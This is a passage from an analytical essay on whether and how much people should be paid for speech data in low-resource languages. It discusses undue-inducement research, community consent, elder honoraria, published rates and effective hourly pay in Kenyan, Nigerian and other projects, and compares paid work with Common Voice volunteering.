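The bargaining argument fits speech in a small language well, because speakers often have only one project to sell to. A strike might even be easier to organise than one among internet users. The Ghanaian project had only 461 Dagaare speakers, so a few hundred refusals would have stopped the collection. But a strike only hurts a buyer who needs that particular language, and a funder can usually move on to another.

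Jonker (2024), in *Is Data Labor?*, explains why many people find it odd to think of data as labour. We tend to call an activity work when it is important and effortful enough to take priority over other things. A professional gamer can tell his family he's busy when he's practising, but someone playing the same game to relax can't. Typing a search query takes little effort, so most people wouldn't say the searcher is working for Google. But Jonker thinks labour law exists because workers bargain from a weak position. Internet users do too, so protections like unions and strikes could make sense for them whether or not browsing feels like work.

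Jonker's doubts about effort don't apply to most speech collection. He accepts that tasks people already do for pay count as labour, which surely covers reading prompts, checking other people's clips for 75 hours, or typing out Bambara. Fair pay is harder to work out for scraped speech. Suppose a Māori broadcaster's programme ended up in Whisper's training data. She was working for a radio station, and OpenAI's copying took none of her time, so an hourly wage would come to zero. If OpenAI owes her money, it looks more like a licence fee.

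Describing speech as labour can also weaken speakers' claim to their recordings. Employers usually own what their employees make, so a project's organisers may feel that paying a good wage entitles them to keep the recordings. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues avoid this problem by giving ownership to the individual, but individual ownership doesn't suit a language that many people share.

### Can the money be too good?

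Research ethics committees often worry that paying too much creates undue inducement, in which money leads people, especially poor people, to accept terms they would otherwise refuse. *Ethical Considerations Regarding Financial Incentives in Plastic Surgery-Related Health Research* quotes the rule in Canada's research ethics code that incentives should "not be so large or attractive as to encourage reckless disregard of risks".

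Halpern, Volpp and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness and ethics of incentives for research participation*, tested this on real patients by randomly varying the payment for joining two American trials. They offered 654 smokers $0, $200 or $500 to join a trial of ways to quit, and 642 hospital patients $0, $100 or $300 to join a trial about walking. Among the smokers, consent rose from 22% to 36% to 47% as the payment rose. Among the hospital patients, it stayed between 43% and 48% whatever the offer.

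Halpern and colleagues found no sign that money weakened the influence of perceived risk on people's decisions, or that it attracted poorer people more strongly. Higher payments also had no significant effect on how long patients spent reading about the risks or how well they understood the trial.

In an accompanying editorial, *Evidence for the Ethics of Incentivizing Clinical Trial Enrollment?*, Ngo, Kim and Chiong (2021) point out that bioethicists don't agree on what undue inducement is. Halpern and colleagues had to choose how large an effect would count, and set the limit at an odds ratio of 2. Suppose that 40% of paid people join, regardless of perceived risk. If perceived risk cuts enrolment among unpaid people from 40% to 25%, the inducement is undue by this test, but if it cuts enrolment to 26%, the inducement is acceptable. Ngo and colleagues are right that the cut-off is an ethical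 choice that no experiment can settle. Still, the upper limits of the estimates ranged only from 0.99 to 1.26, so a much stricter cut-off would have led to the same conclusion.

Money can affect what people choose to learn before they decide. Ambuehl (2024), in *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, offered American students either $3 or $30 to eat insects, and let them pick a video that argued for or against it. At $30, 89% chose the encouraging video, compared with 81% at $3. But judged by the lowest price the students would accept after handling the insects, about a fifth of the choices at $3 were mistakes, compared with just under a tenth at $30. A more cautious calculation showed both larger losses and larger gains at $30, but still gave no reason to allow the deal only at low pay.

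In a second experiment, people accepted between €20 and €80 for a risk of losing €100, and for some, any loss came three months after the payment. People often made mistakes, but about equally often at every level of pay. Ambuehl concluded that capping the payments would not have helped.

Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026), in *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, accept that money doesn't blind people to risk, but they still want a limit. They worry about people who would rather say no but sign because they need the cash. They distinguish reimbursement for costs, compensation for time and trouble, and incentives, which are extra money meant only to persuade. They suggest capping incentives at €100 until there is better evidence. The cap wouldn't apply to reimbursement or compensation, and most pay for speech work is compensation. So even on this stricter view, an elder can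 earn a proper wage for her afternoon, though a large signing bonus would be a problem.

This evidence is reassuring about pay for recording sessions, which carry little immediate risk, but it applies less well to what happens afterwards. An ethics committee had reviewed the risks to Halpern's patients, and a consent form could describe them. A speaker's risks come later, when someone might clone her voice or use the recordings in a product she dislikes, and nobody can list every future use on a form. Biobanks, which store human tissue for research not yet planned, have a similar problem, but they can ask donors for broad consent within stated limits and let them withdraw. A speaker can't really withdraw from a dataset that hundreds of people have already downloaded. Ambuehl's three-month delay is the closest experimental parallel, but his participants knew the maximum they could lose.

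Some of the risks also fall on people who never consented. A developer can build a synthetic voice from very few speakers, so an offer that persuades only a handful may affect everyone who speaks the language. None of these experiments tested for this effect on others, and Halpern and colleagues did not study people for whom the payment was worth a month's income.

Paying less would be a poor response to these risks. A speaker who needs money may well accept the same bad terms for $5 and end up with less. *Filthy Lucre or Fitting Offer?*, published in Bioethics Today, argues that the way to avoid exploiting poor participants is to pay enough to cover their burdens fairly. Improving the terms before mentioning a sum, for example by banning voice cloning, would also help. Better pay may also broaden participation. Benson, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Financial incentives to address representativeness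 in randomized clinical trials*, reanalysed Halpern's data and found that incentives were associated with a smaller gap in enrolment between Black and White patients. Speech projects also have gaps, such as the shortage of women in the Dagbani recordings, but nobody has tested whether higher pay would close them.

### What one speaker can't sell

An elder can sell her time and skill but not the language, because other people speak it and their children will inherit it. She has a claim to pay for her work, and her community has a separate claim to give or refuse consent before outsiders record and release what its members hold in common. Generous fees would not have resolved the Lakota tribal council's objection, and an elder is still owed pay when a council gives its approval. Bird's guided walks met both claims.

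The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples supports the community's claim. Article 13 gives Indigenous peoples the right to revitalise, use and pass on their languages and oral traditions. Canada's federal research funders cite the declaration in the Social Sciences and Humanities Research Council's *Tri-agency guideline on remuneration for Indigenous people participating in funded projects*. Canada's research ethics code also instructs researchers to seek each participant's consent and, when their work is likely to affect a community's welfare, that community's engagement.

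The community's claim has limits too. A woman who describes a market stall in Ewe gives away nothing that belongs to anyone else, and no single body could approve it on behalf of eight million speakers. Giving local leaders a veto might also silence women, young people or anyone who disagrees with them. Community consent seems most important when the group is small, has a recognised way of making decisions, and is sharing stories or sacred knowledge. For everyday talk in a large language, it probably matters more that each speaker understands the terms.

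### Honoraria, and what the codes require

An honorarium is a payment that an institution offers in thanks, usually without a contract. Nipissing University's *Honoraria Policy for Elders and Indigenous Knowledge Holders* (2019) calls it a token of recognition and says it does not compensate anyone for their time. The University of British Columbia's *Indigenous Finance Guidelines* (2023) state that elders don't sell cultural knowledge and that no individual or institution can buy it.

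This view makes sense, because a price on a sacred story suggests that the buyer now owns it. But calling the payment a token also suits a university that wants to pay very little. Other institutions link the sum to the work. Queen's University's *Elder Honorarium* states that elders rank at least as high as visiting scholars and should receive comparable fees. Queen's also covers travel separately and asks staff to honour an elder's customary fee if she has one. The University of Regina's *Honorarium and Activity Guidelines for Respectful Engagement with Elders* counts preparation and the time after an event as part of what an elder gives.

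Published fees give some idea of the amounts. CHCPBC, which regulates health professions in British Columbia, pays elders $250 to $300 to open and close an event, for up to two hours of meeting time (*Compensation for Indigenous Services*, 2024). MEOPAR, a Canadian marine research network, pays its outside expert reviewers $250 for a half day and $500 for more than three hours (*Honorarium Policy*, 2026). At the reviewers' rates, the elder in the invented case would get $250, or $500 if her session overran by five minutes. Indigenous groups have begun to set rates themselves. CARFAC's *Minimum Rates and Best Practices for Compensating Elders, Knowledge Keepers* announces minimum fees for the visual arts, which an Indigenous collective drew up after interviewing elders and arts administrators. The fees also cover elders' helpers.

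The rules on research grants are looser. Canada's funders allow researchers to use grants to pay elders and knowledge keepers, as well as Indigenous people at non-profits who aren't already earning a salary for research. SSHRC explains that the funders set no amount because the right sum depends on the person, the nation and the relationship. The funders provide no additional money for these payments, so they come out of the project's existing budget. Under the Canadian rules, researchers should involve the community and may pay its members, but elders have no set figure they can insist on.

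Fair pay also depends on how the money arrives. UBC wrote its guidelines after elders and other partners complained about its payment process. The University of Toronto's *Payments to Indigenous Payees Guidelines* describes similar problems. Some partners have no access to a bank, powwow dancers expect cash, and others decline to give the identity number that the finance office wants. Toronto's standard terms allow it 35 days to pay. An elder who has paid for her own fuel might reasonably prefer a smaller sum paid on the day.

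### Names on the paper

Credit is another form of payment, and people who work on low-resource languages often don't get it. *Building Better* (Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad, 2024) surveyed 81 researchers and practitioners who between them worked on more than 70 such languages. Over two thirds had at least once gone without proper credit, such as pay for a long labelling task or a part in writing the paper. Of those who had spent from a day to more than a month labelling data, 40% reported negative experiences. Some had received company merchandise for months of work. Junior researchers had heard that joining an online language community was prestigious and would look good on a CV, and others had heard that helping their own language should be reward enough. Some said that prominent people had taken first authorship on papers to which they had contributed little or nothing.

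Ousidhoum and colleagues recruited through social media, mailing lists and direct emails, so people with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Their respondents also worked in the field, and probably few were like the woman in Keta. We therefore can't estimate from the survey how often speakers go without credit. But if people who know the customs of academic publishing can go uncredited, speakers who have never read a research paper are unlikely to be better protected.

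Ousidhoum and colleagues recommend paying annotators, for example under binding contracts, and agreeing on authorship before a project starts. They also recommend telling annotators which contributions can make them co-authors, such as analysing a model's errors in their language or choosing examples that fit the culture. Co-authorship would help the students and lecturers who transcribe, since a publication can advance their careers. It would do less for an elder, who may care more about having her name on the recording and a copy for her grandchildren. Other speakers don't want to be named. Projects usually remove names before release to protect privacy, which also removes the credit, so they need to ask each speaker whether she wants to be named.

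CLEAR Global gives contributors credit that doesn't depend on a paper. According to *Strategies to keep people involved*, it thanks them publicly as well as paying them, and treats promotion from recording to validation as a reward, with the title of "trusted linguist". For someone who will never write a research paper, that promotion may be worth more than authorship, as long as validation pays better than recording.

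## What are speakers, validators and transcribers paid, and on what terms?

Few speech projects publish what they pay. Those that publish rates use different units, including the sentence, the clip, the hour of audio and the hour of work, so rates that look similar can amount to very different pay. *AfriVoices-KE* (Wanzare, Amol and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest list, with a rate for nearly every job in a Kenyan project that recorded 3,005 hours of speech from 4,677 people in Dholuo, Kikuyu, Kalenjin, Maasai and Somali. *NaijaS2ST* (Maltais, Jeon and colleagues, 2026), from Nigeria, gives one rate, for reading news sentences aloud in Hausa, Igbo, Yorùbá, Nigerian Pidgin or English.

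### The published rates

The Kenyan project paid speakers per validated hour, meaning an hour of audio that had passed validation, so they earned nothing for rejected clips. The Nigerian project paid by the number of sentences recorded.

The table also includes Karya, an Indian company that pays people on low incomes to record and label data on their phones. Its rate comes from NDTV's *Why Manu Chopra's AI Startup Karya Pays Rs 450 An Hour*. The last row covers Vavanagi, the Hula community's platform in Papua New Guinea. Dollar figures for Kenya use Wanzare and colleagues' exchange rate of 130 shillings to the dollar.

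| Project | Job | Published rate | In US dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| AfriVoices-KE | Speaking | Ksh 2,000 per validated hour | About $15 |
| AfriVoices-KE | Validating a recording | Ksh 3 per item | About 2 cents |
| AfriVoices-KE | Transcribing | Ksh 5,000 per hour | $38 |
| AfriVoices-KE | Reviewing transcripts | Ksh 3,500 per hour of review | $27 |
| AfriVoices-KE | Writing or translating a sentence | Ksh 10 each | 8 cents |
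| AfriVoices-KE | Writing a picture prompt in two languages | Ksh 15 each | 12 cents |
| AfriVoices-KE | Recruiting a Maasai or Somali speaker | Ksh 700 per speaker who completed a validated hour | About $5 |
| NaijaS2ST | Reading aloud | $15 per 250 sentences | 6 cents a sentence |
| Karya | Reading aloud | About Rs 455 per hour | $5 |
| Vavanagi | Contributing a sentence | 0.10 kina each | 2 to 3 cents |

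Kenyan and Nigerian speakers earned almost the same per hour of audio. For Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, the Nigerian team had 72 speakers per language read 250 sentences each. Dividing each language's recorded hours by 72 gives 56 to 62 minutes per person. A Nigerian speaker therefore earned $15 for about an hour of recorded audio, while a Kenyan speaker earned $15 for an hour of validated audio.

Karya's $5 is harder to compare because it is unclear what it covers. If it is for an hour of finished audio, it is a third of the Kenyan rate, but if it is for an hour of someone's time, the two are close.

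### What an hour of recording earns

The best way to compare these jobs is by effective hourly pay, which is what a contributor earns for every hour the job takes, after rejected work and costs:

effective hourly pay = (rate × amount submitted × share accepted − costs) ÷ total hours spent

Projects rarely report the total hours, so they have to be estimated. For scripted speech, Wanzare and colleagues found in pilot trials that an hour of raw audio contains about 350 sentences, while a validated hour needs 800 to 1,000. The first figure is probably how many sentences a person gets through in an hour of recording, including the gaps, and the second is how many it takes to fill an hour with speech. If both figures referred to the same kind of hour, validators would have had to reject more than half of what speakers read, but they rejected only about 1.5% to 5% of scripted clips.

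On that assumption, a validated hour takes between 2.3 and 2.9 hours to record, so Ksh 2,000 works out to between Ksh 700 and Ksh 875 per hour of recording, or about $5.40 to $6.70. The estimate is somewhat higher, about Ksh 1,100, when based on the finished dataset. Its scripted clips average six seconds, so an hour contains 600 of them, which take 1.8 hours to record at 350 sentences an hour with 5% rejected.

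Most of the collection is unscripted, though, and the time speakers spend on it has to be guessed. Clips averaged 45 to 65 seconds, depending on the language, and validators rejected 6% to 17% of them, so a speaker had to submit about 59 to 96 clips to produce one validated hour. If she spent another minute on each clip choosing a prompt, thinking and listening back, she would work for 2 to 2.8 hours and earn Ksh 710 to Ksh 980 an hour, about the same as for reading.

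These estimates count only the time spent recording. Speakers also had to attend training and register on an app that often crashed at first and used a lot of mobile data. A student in Kisumu might spend an hour in training, an hour travelling there and back, and Ksh 150 on the bus and data. If she records one validated hour in 2.6 hours, she earns Ksh 1,850 after these expenses for 4.6 hours, or about Ksh 400 an hour. The average contributor had only 38 minutes of accepted audio and, on the same assumptions, would earn about Ksh 310 an hour, because the two hours of training and travel are spread over less recording. A project could therefore raise effective pay without changing its rate by paying for training or giving each speaker more to record.

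Wanzare and colleagues write that the project set every rate above Kenya's minimum wage, but they don't show the calculation. Kenya's 2024 wage order set about Ksh 16,100 a month for a general labourer in Nairobi, which is a little over Ksh 80 an hour in a 45-hour week. The order sets higher hourly rates for casual work, but still well under Ksh 200, and lower rates for rural areas. Even the student with the bus fare earns at least twice the casual rate, so the claim looks right for speakers, and would still be right if Kenya has raised the minimum since.

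The same method gives a higher figure for Nigeria. Sentences there lasted 13 to 15 seconds. If a reader needed ten seconds between them, 250 sentences took about an hour and 40 minutes, and $15 comes to about $9 an hour. Longer sentences mean fewer pauses per minute of audio, so people given long sentences to read earn more for each hour they work under a rate per hour of audio, and less under a rate per sentence, than people given short ones.

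### Why validators and transcribers may earn less than speakers

Validators in Kenya probably earned less for their time than speakers did. Wanzare and colleagues report that validators earned Ksh 3 per "sentence-voice pair" in the unscripted collection. Unscripted clips last about a minute, so a validator who played each one once without pausing would check 55 to 80 an hour and earn Ksh 165 to 240. But "sentence-voice pair" sounds more like scripted speech, where validators compare a clip with a written sentence, so the rate may have applied there instead. A validator who took six seconds to listen and ten to read and decide would check 225 scripted clips an hour and earn about Ksh 675, roughly the low end of the hourly range for reading aloud.

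Validators had the advantage of more work. Each language had 20 to 40 validators for unscripted speech and several hundred speakers, so a validator could expect days of paid listening, while a speaker might get an afternoon's work. Someone looking for income might sensibly choose validation despite the lower rate.

The transcribers' rate of Ksh 5,000 per hour almost certainly means per hour of audio, though Wanzare and colleagues don't specify. The project transcribed at least 1,700 hours of audio. If each hour took about 30 hours of work, as it did for Bambara transcribers in Mali, paying Ksh 5,000 per hour of work would have cost about $2 million. That is nearly the whole foundation grant for a project that also covered Nigeria and South Africa. A full-time transcriber paid that way would have earned about $6,000 a month.

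If the rate is per hour of audio, a transcriber's pay depends on how fast she works. At the Bambara pace she earns about Ksh 165 an hour, which is close to the minimum for casual work and about a fifth of what speakers earn. If each hour of audio takes her ten hours, she earns Ksh 500 an hour. To match even the lowest estimate for speakers, she has to transcribe an hour of audio in about seven hours, which professional English transcribers do easily.

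| Job in AfriVoices-KE | Assumption | Ksh per hour of work |
|---|---|---|
| Reading sentences | 350 sentences an hour, 800 to 1,000 per validated hour | 700 to 875 |
| Talking freely | One extra minute for each clip | 710 to 980 |
| Validating scripted speech | 16 seconds per clip | About 675 |
| Validating unscripted speech | Each clip heard once, without pauses | 165 to 240 |
| Transcribing at ten hours per hour of audio | Ksh 5,000 buys an hour of audio | 500 |
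| Transcribing at the Bambara pace | Ksh 5,000 buys an hour of audio | About 165 |

Nobody has published how long the Kenyan transcribers took, and they may have been much quicker than the Malians. But several of the project's rules would have slowed them down. They had to tag every switch into another language, mark each pause longer than two seconds, and follow the conventions for diacritics. Before typing anything, they had to listen for background noise or a second speaker and reject the file if they heard either. Wanzare and colleagues report that noisy or quiet recordings took longer to transcribe. At a flat rate per hour of audio, a transcriber earns less per hour of work on these recordings.

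This ordering is odd, because fewer people can write these languages than speak them. One possible reason is that Ksh 5,000 looks generous beside Ksh 2,000 if you ignore how long the work takes. A project could measure that cheaply by timing a few transcribers for a week before setting the rate.

The reviewers' Ksh 3,500 "per hour of review" is ambiguous in the same way. If the rate is for an hour of a reviewer's time, reviewers earned about twenty times as much an hour as a transcriber working at the Bambara pace, which seems unlikely.

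### How much of the money reached speakers

At Ksh 2,000 an hour, the project paid about Ksh 6 million ($46,000) for 3,005 hours of speech, an average of just under $10 for each of the 4,677 people. Average pay ranged from about Ksh 1,130 for Kikuyu speakers to Ksh 1,590 for Somali speakers, who recorded more per person.

That $46,000 is harder to compare with the budget, because Wanzare and colleagues give their Gates Foundation grant number but not the amount. The Kenyan collection was one of three in the African Next Voices project. Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages* reports that the Gates grant for the whole project was $2.2 million, for 9,000 hours in 18 languages across Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Marivate, Adebara and Wanzare (2025), who led the work in the three countries, add that Meta also contributed, so the full budget was larger.

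If Kenya received a third of the $2.2 million, in line with its third of the hours, it had about $730,000, and speakers got roughly 6% of that. Transcribers would have received between $67,000 and $82,000, depending on how much of the Kikuyu and Kalenjin speech they finished. Validators would have received about $13,000 if one person checked each clip. Together the three groups would have received less than a fifth of Kenya's share. The split between countries is a guess, but even if Kenya had only $400,000, speakers received less than 12% of it.

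A low share isn't necessarily unfair. The project also had to build an app, find or write prompts, pay staff, and send field teams to counties far from Nairobi, and paying speakers more wouldn't reduce those costs. Still, on these figures the project could have doubled every speaker's pay for another $46,000, about 6% of its budget. Speakers' pay was also low compared with other project costs. The coordinator who recruited a Maasai speaker earned Ksh 700 when the speaker finished her hour, over a third of what the speaker earned for recording it. A night's accommodation for a field worker cost Ksh 3,000 to 5,000, more than a speaker received for a validated hour.

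The best argument for the existing rate is that enough people accepted it for the project to reach its target of about 3,000 hours, so higher pay might have added nothing. But the project had trouble recruiting people over 50 and, in some areas, women, and nobody tested whether a higher rate would have brought in more of them.

### Who got the work

Most of the money went to well-educated people. The Kenyan contributors had far more schooling than the average Kenyan adult, with 64% having tertiary education, 20% having finished their education at high school and under 3% at primary school. The work did reach people who could use the money, as about 28% were unemployed, 26% were students, 26% were self-employed and only 9% had a job with an employer.

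The project's design explains much of this. Scripted speech needs fluent readers, and Kenyan schools teach mainly in English and Swahili. The app didn't work reliably on older, cheaper phones, and clips were hard to upload where the network was weak. Contributors had to choose prompts, check noise levels and follow a dashboard, which is easier for a student than for a herder in his sixties. The project could have lent people phones and had a field worker sit with them, as the Ghanaian team did with borrowed tablets, but that costs more per hour of audio.

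In Nigeria, Maltais and colleagues hired an academic to coordinate each language, and the coordinators recruited speakers from their own universities and communities and from among close family and friends. Recruiting this way is quick, and it probably helped with trust, since people are more likely to believe a promise of $15 from a cousin than from a stranger. But speakers who were poor and had no connection to a university were unlikely to hear about the job.

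### Rejected clips, identity documents and waiting for money

A speaker whose clips fail validation at the highest Kenyan rate, 17%, loses Ksh 340 for every hour of audio she submits. How fair that is depends on why the clips fail and what she can do about it. Wanzare and colleagues classed about half the rejections as general poor quality, based on validators' notes such as "bad record" and "problematic". Another 30% were for background noise, 9% for long pauses or slow speech, 9% for voices that were too quiet or unclear, and only a tiny fraction for using the wrong language.

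A speaker can't tell from the note "problematic" what to do differently. The other reasons for rejection are harder to avoid for people with less money or schooling. Someone who shares one room with her children can't easily get rid of background noise, and someone who seldom reads her own language will read it slowly. Wanzare and colleagues recommend standard categories for rejection, better feedback and more checks before a clip is submitted. The app already measured noise before each recording and showed speakers a running count of accepted, rejected and pending clips, which many found motivating. More senior reviewers audited the validators, but the project describes no way for a speaker to appeal.

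Paying only for accepted audio gives speakers more reason to find a quiet place and read with care. The Nigerian project instead paid its $15 for recording 250 sentences, whether or not the audio later passed quality checks. It discarded 24% of the Nigerian Pidgin audio in its training set, 13% of the Igbo and 3% of the Yorùbá. Pidgin speakers would have lost about a quarter of their pay under the Kenyan rule, but the Nigerian project bore the loss itself. Maltais and colleagues couldn't afford to re-record the discarded training sentences, and replaced bad clips only in the smaller sets used to tune and test models.

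As a compromise, a project could pay a basic rate for the session and add a bonus for accepted clips, or let speakers redo rejected ones. Fairwork, a research project based at Oxford that scores companies on how they treat workers, now requires something close to the basic rate. Under its November 2025 principles, people must earn at least the local minimum wage for all the hours they work, whatever their contract. Employers must also pay on time and in full, and explain how they calculate wages. Fairwork's separate principles for AI work add that pay should reflect all the time and effort a job requires. By these standards, the Kenyan speakers' piece rate is comfortably high enough, but the transcribers' rate might be too low for anyone who works slowly.

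Many Kenyan speakers disliked giving the identity and phone numbers that the project needed to pay them. Many also expected cash as soon as they finished, and were suspicious when they learned they would be paid later. Both reactions make sense in a country where online scams are common. The project kept personal details apart from the recordings, and relied on local mobilisers, government offices and WhatsApp groups to gain people's trust. A mobiliser who knows everyone in the village can vouch for the project, but people will also blame her if the money is late.

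It is also unclear whether the project paid people who stopped early. Coordinators for Maasai and Somali earned their fee only when a speaker completed the required hour, but the average Maasai speaker had about 38 minutes accepted and the average Somali speaker about 48, so some people clearly fell short. The hour may have been only a target, but if speakers also had to complete it to be paid, many people recorded without pay.

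Very few of these people were employees. Wanzare and colleagues mention formal contracts only for the resource people who coordinated the fieldwork. Speakers agreed to terms in the app before creating a profile. They had no claim to sick pay, notice or more work, and probably few expected these for an afternoon's recording. The lack of protection matters more for transcribers and validators, who did weeks of skilled work.

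### Holding back pay at the Cameroon camp

Some projects deliberately delay part of the payment. *Speech Technologies Datasets for African Under-Served Languages* (Ngue Um, Tyers and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection camp that the Institute of African Digital Humanities ran in Cameroon on 9–14 September 2024, with money from Mozilla's Common Voice. About 70 people came, representing 31 languages, usually in teams of two. Three were professional linguists, and most of the others were teachers, translators, literacy workers or enthusiasts. Each team had to supply at least 1,000 sentences beforehand, then record and validate ten hours of speech.

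The organisers paid cash, but held back part of it from any team that hadn't reached ten hours by the end of the camp, and paid the rest once the team met the target. This worked in that the teams produced more than 300 hours in 30 days, but after the final payment, contributions in every language dropped sharply or stopped.

Ngue Um and colleagues don't report how much they paid, so nobody can calculate an hourly rate, but the Kenyan figures allow a rough estimate of the workload. Ten validated hours would take 23 to 29 hours to record. Common Voice has two people check each clip, which adds at least 20 hours of listening. So each team owed 43 to 49 hours of work, besides finding the sentences. Some teams first submitted Bible texts, which the organisers had ruled out, and had to start again. Others had to retype old manuscripts because the scanning software garbled the letters. Several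 teams dropped out before the camp and may not have been paid for any sentences they had already collected.

Team members could share this work with other speakers. Common Voice's figures from October 2024 list 13 people for the 11 hours in Duala and 12 for the 11 hours in Mbo. Even so, withholding pay moved the risk of delay from the organisers to the teams, who could not control all of the delays. Most teams worked fastest during the six days of the camp. Ngue Um and colleagues attribute this to the company of other teams and to the trouble people had afterwards with electricity, internet access and distractions at home. A team from a village with frequent power cuts would wait longer for its money than a team from Yaoundé, even if both worked equally hard. Fairwork's rule on paying in full and on time would probably prohibit the arrangement if the money counts as wages. The arrangement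 is easier to defend if the money is a bonus for finishing.

Ngue Um and colleagues are uneasy about how effective payment was at drawing contributions. They write that paying for participation exposes contributors' economic vulnerability, and they worry about how that affects the quality of the recordings. But the fall in contributions doesn't prove that anyone did poor work, because people generally stop doing a job when the pay stops, however well they did it.

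### What commercial companies pay

Universities and non-profits publish their rates more often than companies do. TIME reported in 2023 that most firms in the data industry, then worth about $2 billion a year, paid workers close to the legal minimum while selling the results to foreign clients at a large mark-up. The report covered data work in general, including image labelling, so pay for speech work may differ.

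The two sectors also overlap. Way With Words' *African Speech Collection Datasets* advertises ready-made recordings in under-represented African languages for licensing. The company gave technical help to AfriVoices-KE and worked on the South African collection. Speakers could judge whether a commercial offer is fair by comparing it with the published Kenyan and Nigerian rates of about $15 per hour of audio, though neither project sold its recordings. A company that expects to license the recordings many times can probably afford to pay more.

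Karya is the main exception to the secrecy. It pays $5 an hour, far above the usual local minimum in rural India, and plans to raise that rate. The Karya Institute, its internal research unit, intends to issue workers a "digital skills passport" with 20 levels. Pay would start at $5 an hour, rise to $7 at level two and $10 at level three, and reach $25 at the top. If Karya carries this out, workers who moved from recording to harder work would get a raise each time, which isn't guaranteed under the Kenyan rates.

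### Organising, and codes of conduct

In Kenya, data workers have started to organise through the Data Labelers Association, which represents people who label images, moderate content and transcribe speech for a living. In *Human Capital*, its founding president, Kinyua (2026), describes people who worked for a full month, received nothing and had nobody to complain to. Companies can close a worker's account without giving a reason. Workers often don't know which company they work for or what their work will be used to build.

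Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports that many of them earn just a few dollars a day. The association is asking for better pay, benefits and mental health care, and an end to strict non-disclosure agreements. Such agreements can also keep pay low, because people can't easily compare rates they aren't allowed to discuss.

Kinyua has found that publicly naming companies works better than going to court, since firms like Meta dislike bad publicity. Kinyua says that a 2024 change in Kenyan law lets workers sue only the outsourcing firm that hired them, not the technology company that ordered the work. The association has joined with drivers and delivery workers in an African Tech Workers Movement, and with gig workers in the Philippines, the United States and elsewhere. A visit by a German works council, an elected body that represents a firm's employees, inspired the founders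 to start the association.

An association like this suits transcribers and validators better than speakers. A speaker who records for an afternoon and earns $10 has little reason to pay dues or attend meetings. Transcribers work for weeks and are hard to replace, so they would gain more by refusing a low rate together.

Public shaming may also work less well in speech collection, because a university that runs out of money for transcription is a much less appealing target than Meta. But Google and Meta staff advised the Kenyan project, the Gates Foundation paid for it, and all three organisations care about their reputations.

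Codes of conduct ask employers to bind themselves. In 2025 Karya wrote one with the Aapti Institute, a research organisation in Bengaluru. According to Karya's *End of The Year 2025* (2025), it sets working standards for businesses on fair pay, informed consent, grievances and transparency. Karya has begun using the code to find weak points in its own operations. Partners who run projects on its platform in Kenya and Ethiopia work under shared rules on consent, wages and complaints. These rules could matter more than the text of the code because they are built into the software that pays people. But a voluntary code leaves the company to judge itself, and the firms that pay worst are unlikely to adopt it.

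Laws would cover those firms too. The International Labour Organisation adopted a convention on decent work in the platform economy in June 2026, as two Aapti researchers explain in The Wire's *India Wants to Lead the AI Race*. It binds only the countries that ratify it. The researchers add that platform rules fit data work imperfectly, since technology firms often hire people through a chain of vendors in several countries. *Fragmented Responsibility* (2026), by the Aapti Institute and Germany's development agency GIZ, reports on consultations about these problems with people who work in labour, advocacy, research, journalism and policy.

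In speech projects, a foundation likewise pays a university, which pays a coordinator, who recruits the speaker. The foundation is in the best position to raise standards because it can make them a condition of the grant. It could require every project to publish its rates, time a sample of the work and report what each group earned per hour.

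## Should speakers be paid or asked to volunteer?

The Kenyan and Nigerian projects paid speakers about $15 for each hour of audio. On Common Voice, Mozilla's open collection of speech, people have recorded nearly 39,000 hours, mostly without pay. Organisers of volunteer campaigns have good arguments for asking people to donate recordings, some of which concern the speakers' interests more than the budget.

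### The case for volunteering

Volunteers can create a dataset that nobody has bought. Mozilla Foundation's *Common Voice 18 Dataset Release* describes the collection as "a community effort" by speakers, language activists, technologists and academics. Mozilla publishes it under CC0, which waives all copyright, so a student in Accra with no budget can use it on the same terms as Google. Paying speakers would complicate this, because people who pay for work tend to think they own it.

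Pride in a language can also lead volunteers to record a lot of speech. More than 60 million people speak Pashto, but in mid-2023 Common Voice held only an hour and a half of it. *Pashto Common Voice* (2026) describes how volunteers ran a Facebook page, made tutorial videos in Pashto, and talked about making technology accessible rather than about collecting data. The number of recorded speakers rose from 9 in the March 2024 release to 971 in the June release. *From Scarcity to Scale* (Jahani, Dawodi and Baktash, 2026) reports that the collection had reached 2,769 hours by the end of 2025. At the Kenyan rate, that much speech would have cost over $40,000, which few diaspora groups could raise.

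The remaining argument is that payment can pressure people into taking part. A person who needs $15 may find it hard to turn down a recording session she dislikes, whereas she would lose no money by refusing an unpaid one. But unpaid requests can also be hard to refuse, especially if they come from a teacher or a village chief.

### How Common Voice works and who contributes

Before anyone can record, speakers of a language translate the Mozilla Common Voice website and collect copyright-free sentences. For scripted speech, one volunteer reads a sentence aloud and two others check the clip. The newer spontaneous format takes more work. According to the project's *Welcome to Spontaneous Speech*, one person answers a question in her own words, another transcribes the answer, and another volunteer checks the transcript against the audio.

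In December 2025, Mozilla Common Voice's scripted collection had 38,932 hours of speech in 289 languages, and 25,886 of those hours had been validated, according to *Release live* (2025). The June 2026 release added 598 hours. More than a million people have contributed, but they are spread very unevenly across languages. *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) lists more hours of Catalan than the English datasheet lists of English, from about a third as many speakers. Catalan speakers gave about six minutes each on average, and English speakers a little over two.

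These averages hide large differences. Jahani and colleagues found that a few people contributed far more than most to the Pashto collection. It is hard to tell whether volunteers are richer or better educated than other speakers. Mozilla left demographic details out of its December 2025 release of spontaneous speech, though it planned to add them later.

Common Voice also relies partly on funding. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta supported a Mozilla fund that brought in more than 170 language communities. The organisers of the Cameroon camp had Common Voice funding and paid their teams in cash. So the platform shows that many people will give a few minutes of speech, but not that a language community can build a dataset without funding.

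### What volunteers left undone in Puno

*Building Community-Centred NLP Resources for Puno Quechua* (Huaman, Gamarra Lafuente and colleagues, 2026) describes a volunteer campaign in the Puno region of Peru, where about 465,000 people speak the language. The campaign ran in January and February 2026 with a local university and a community group called Illariy Ch'aska. The organisers wrote questions about farming, health care and technology, and let people choose whether to read, speak, listen or write. Contributors received certificates and vouchers, but the paper doesn't give the vouchers' value.

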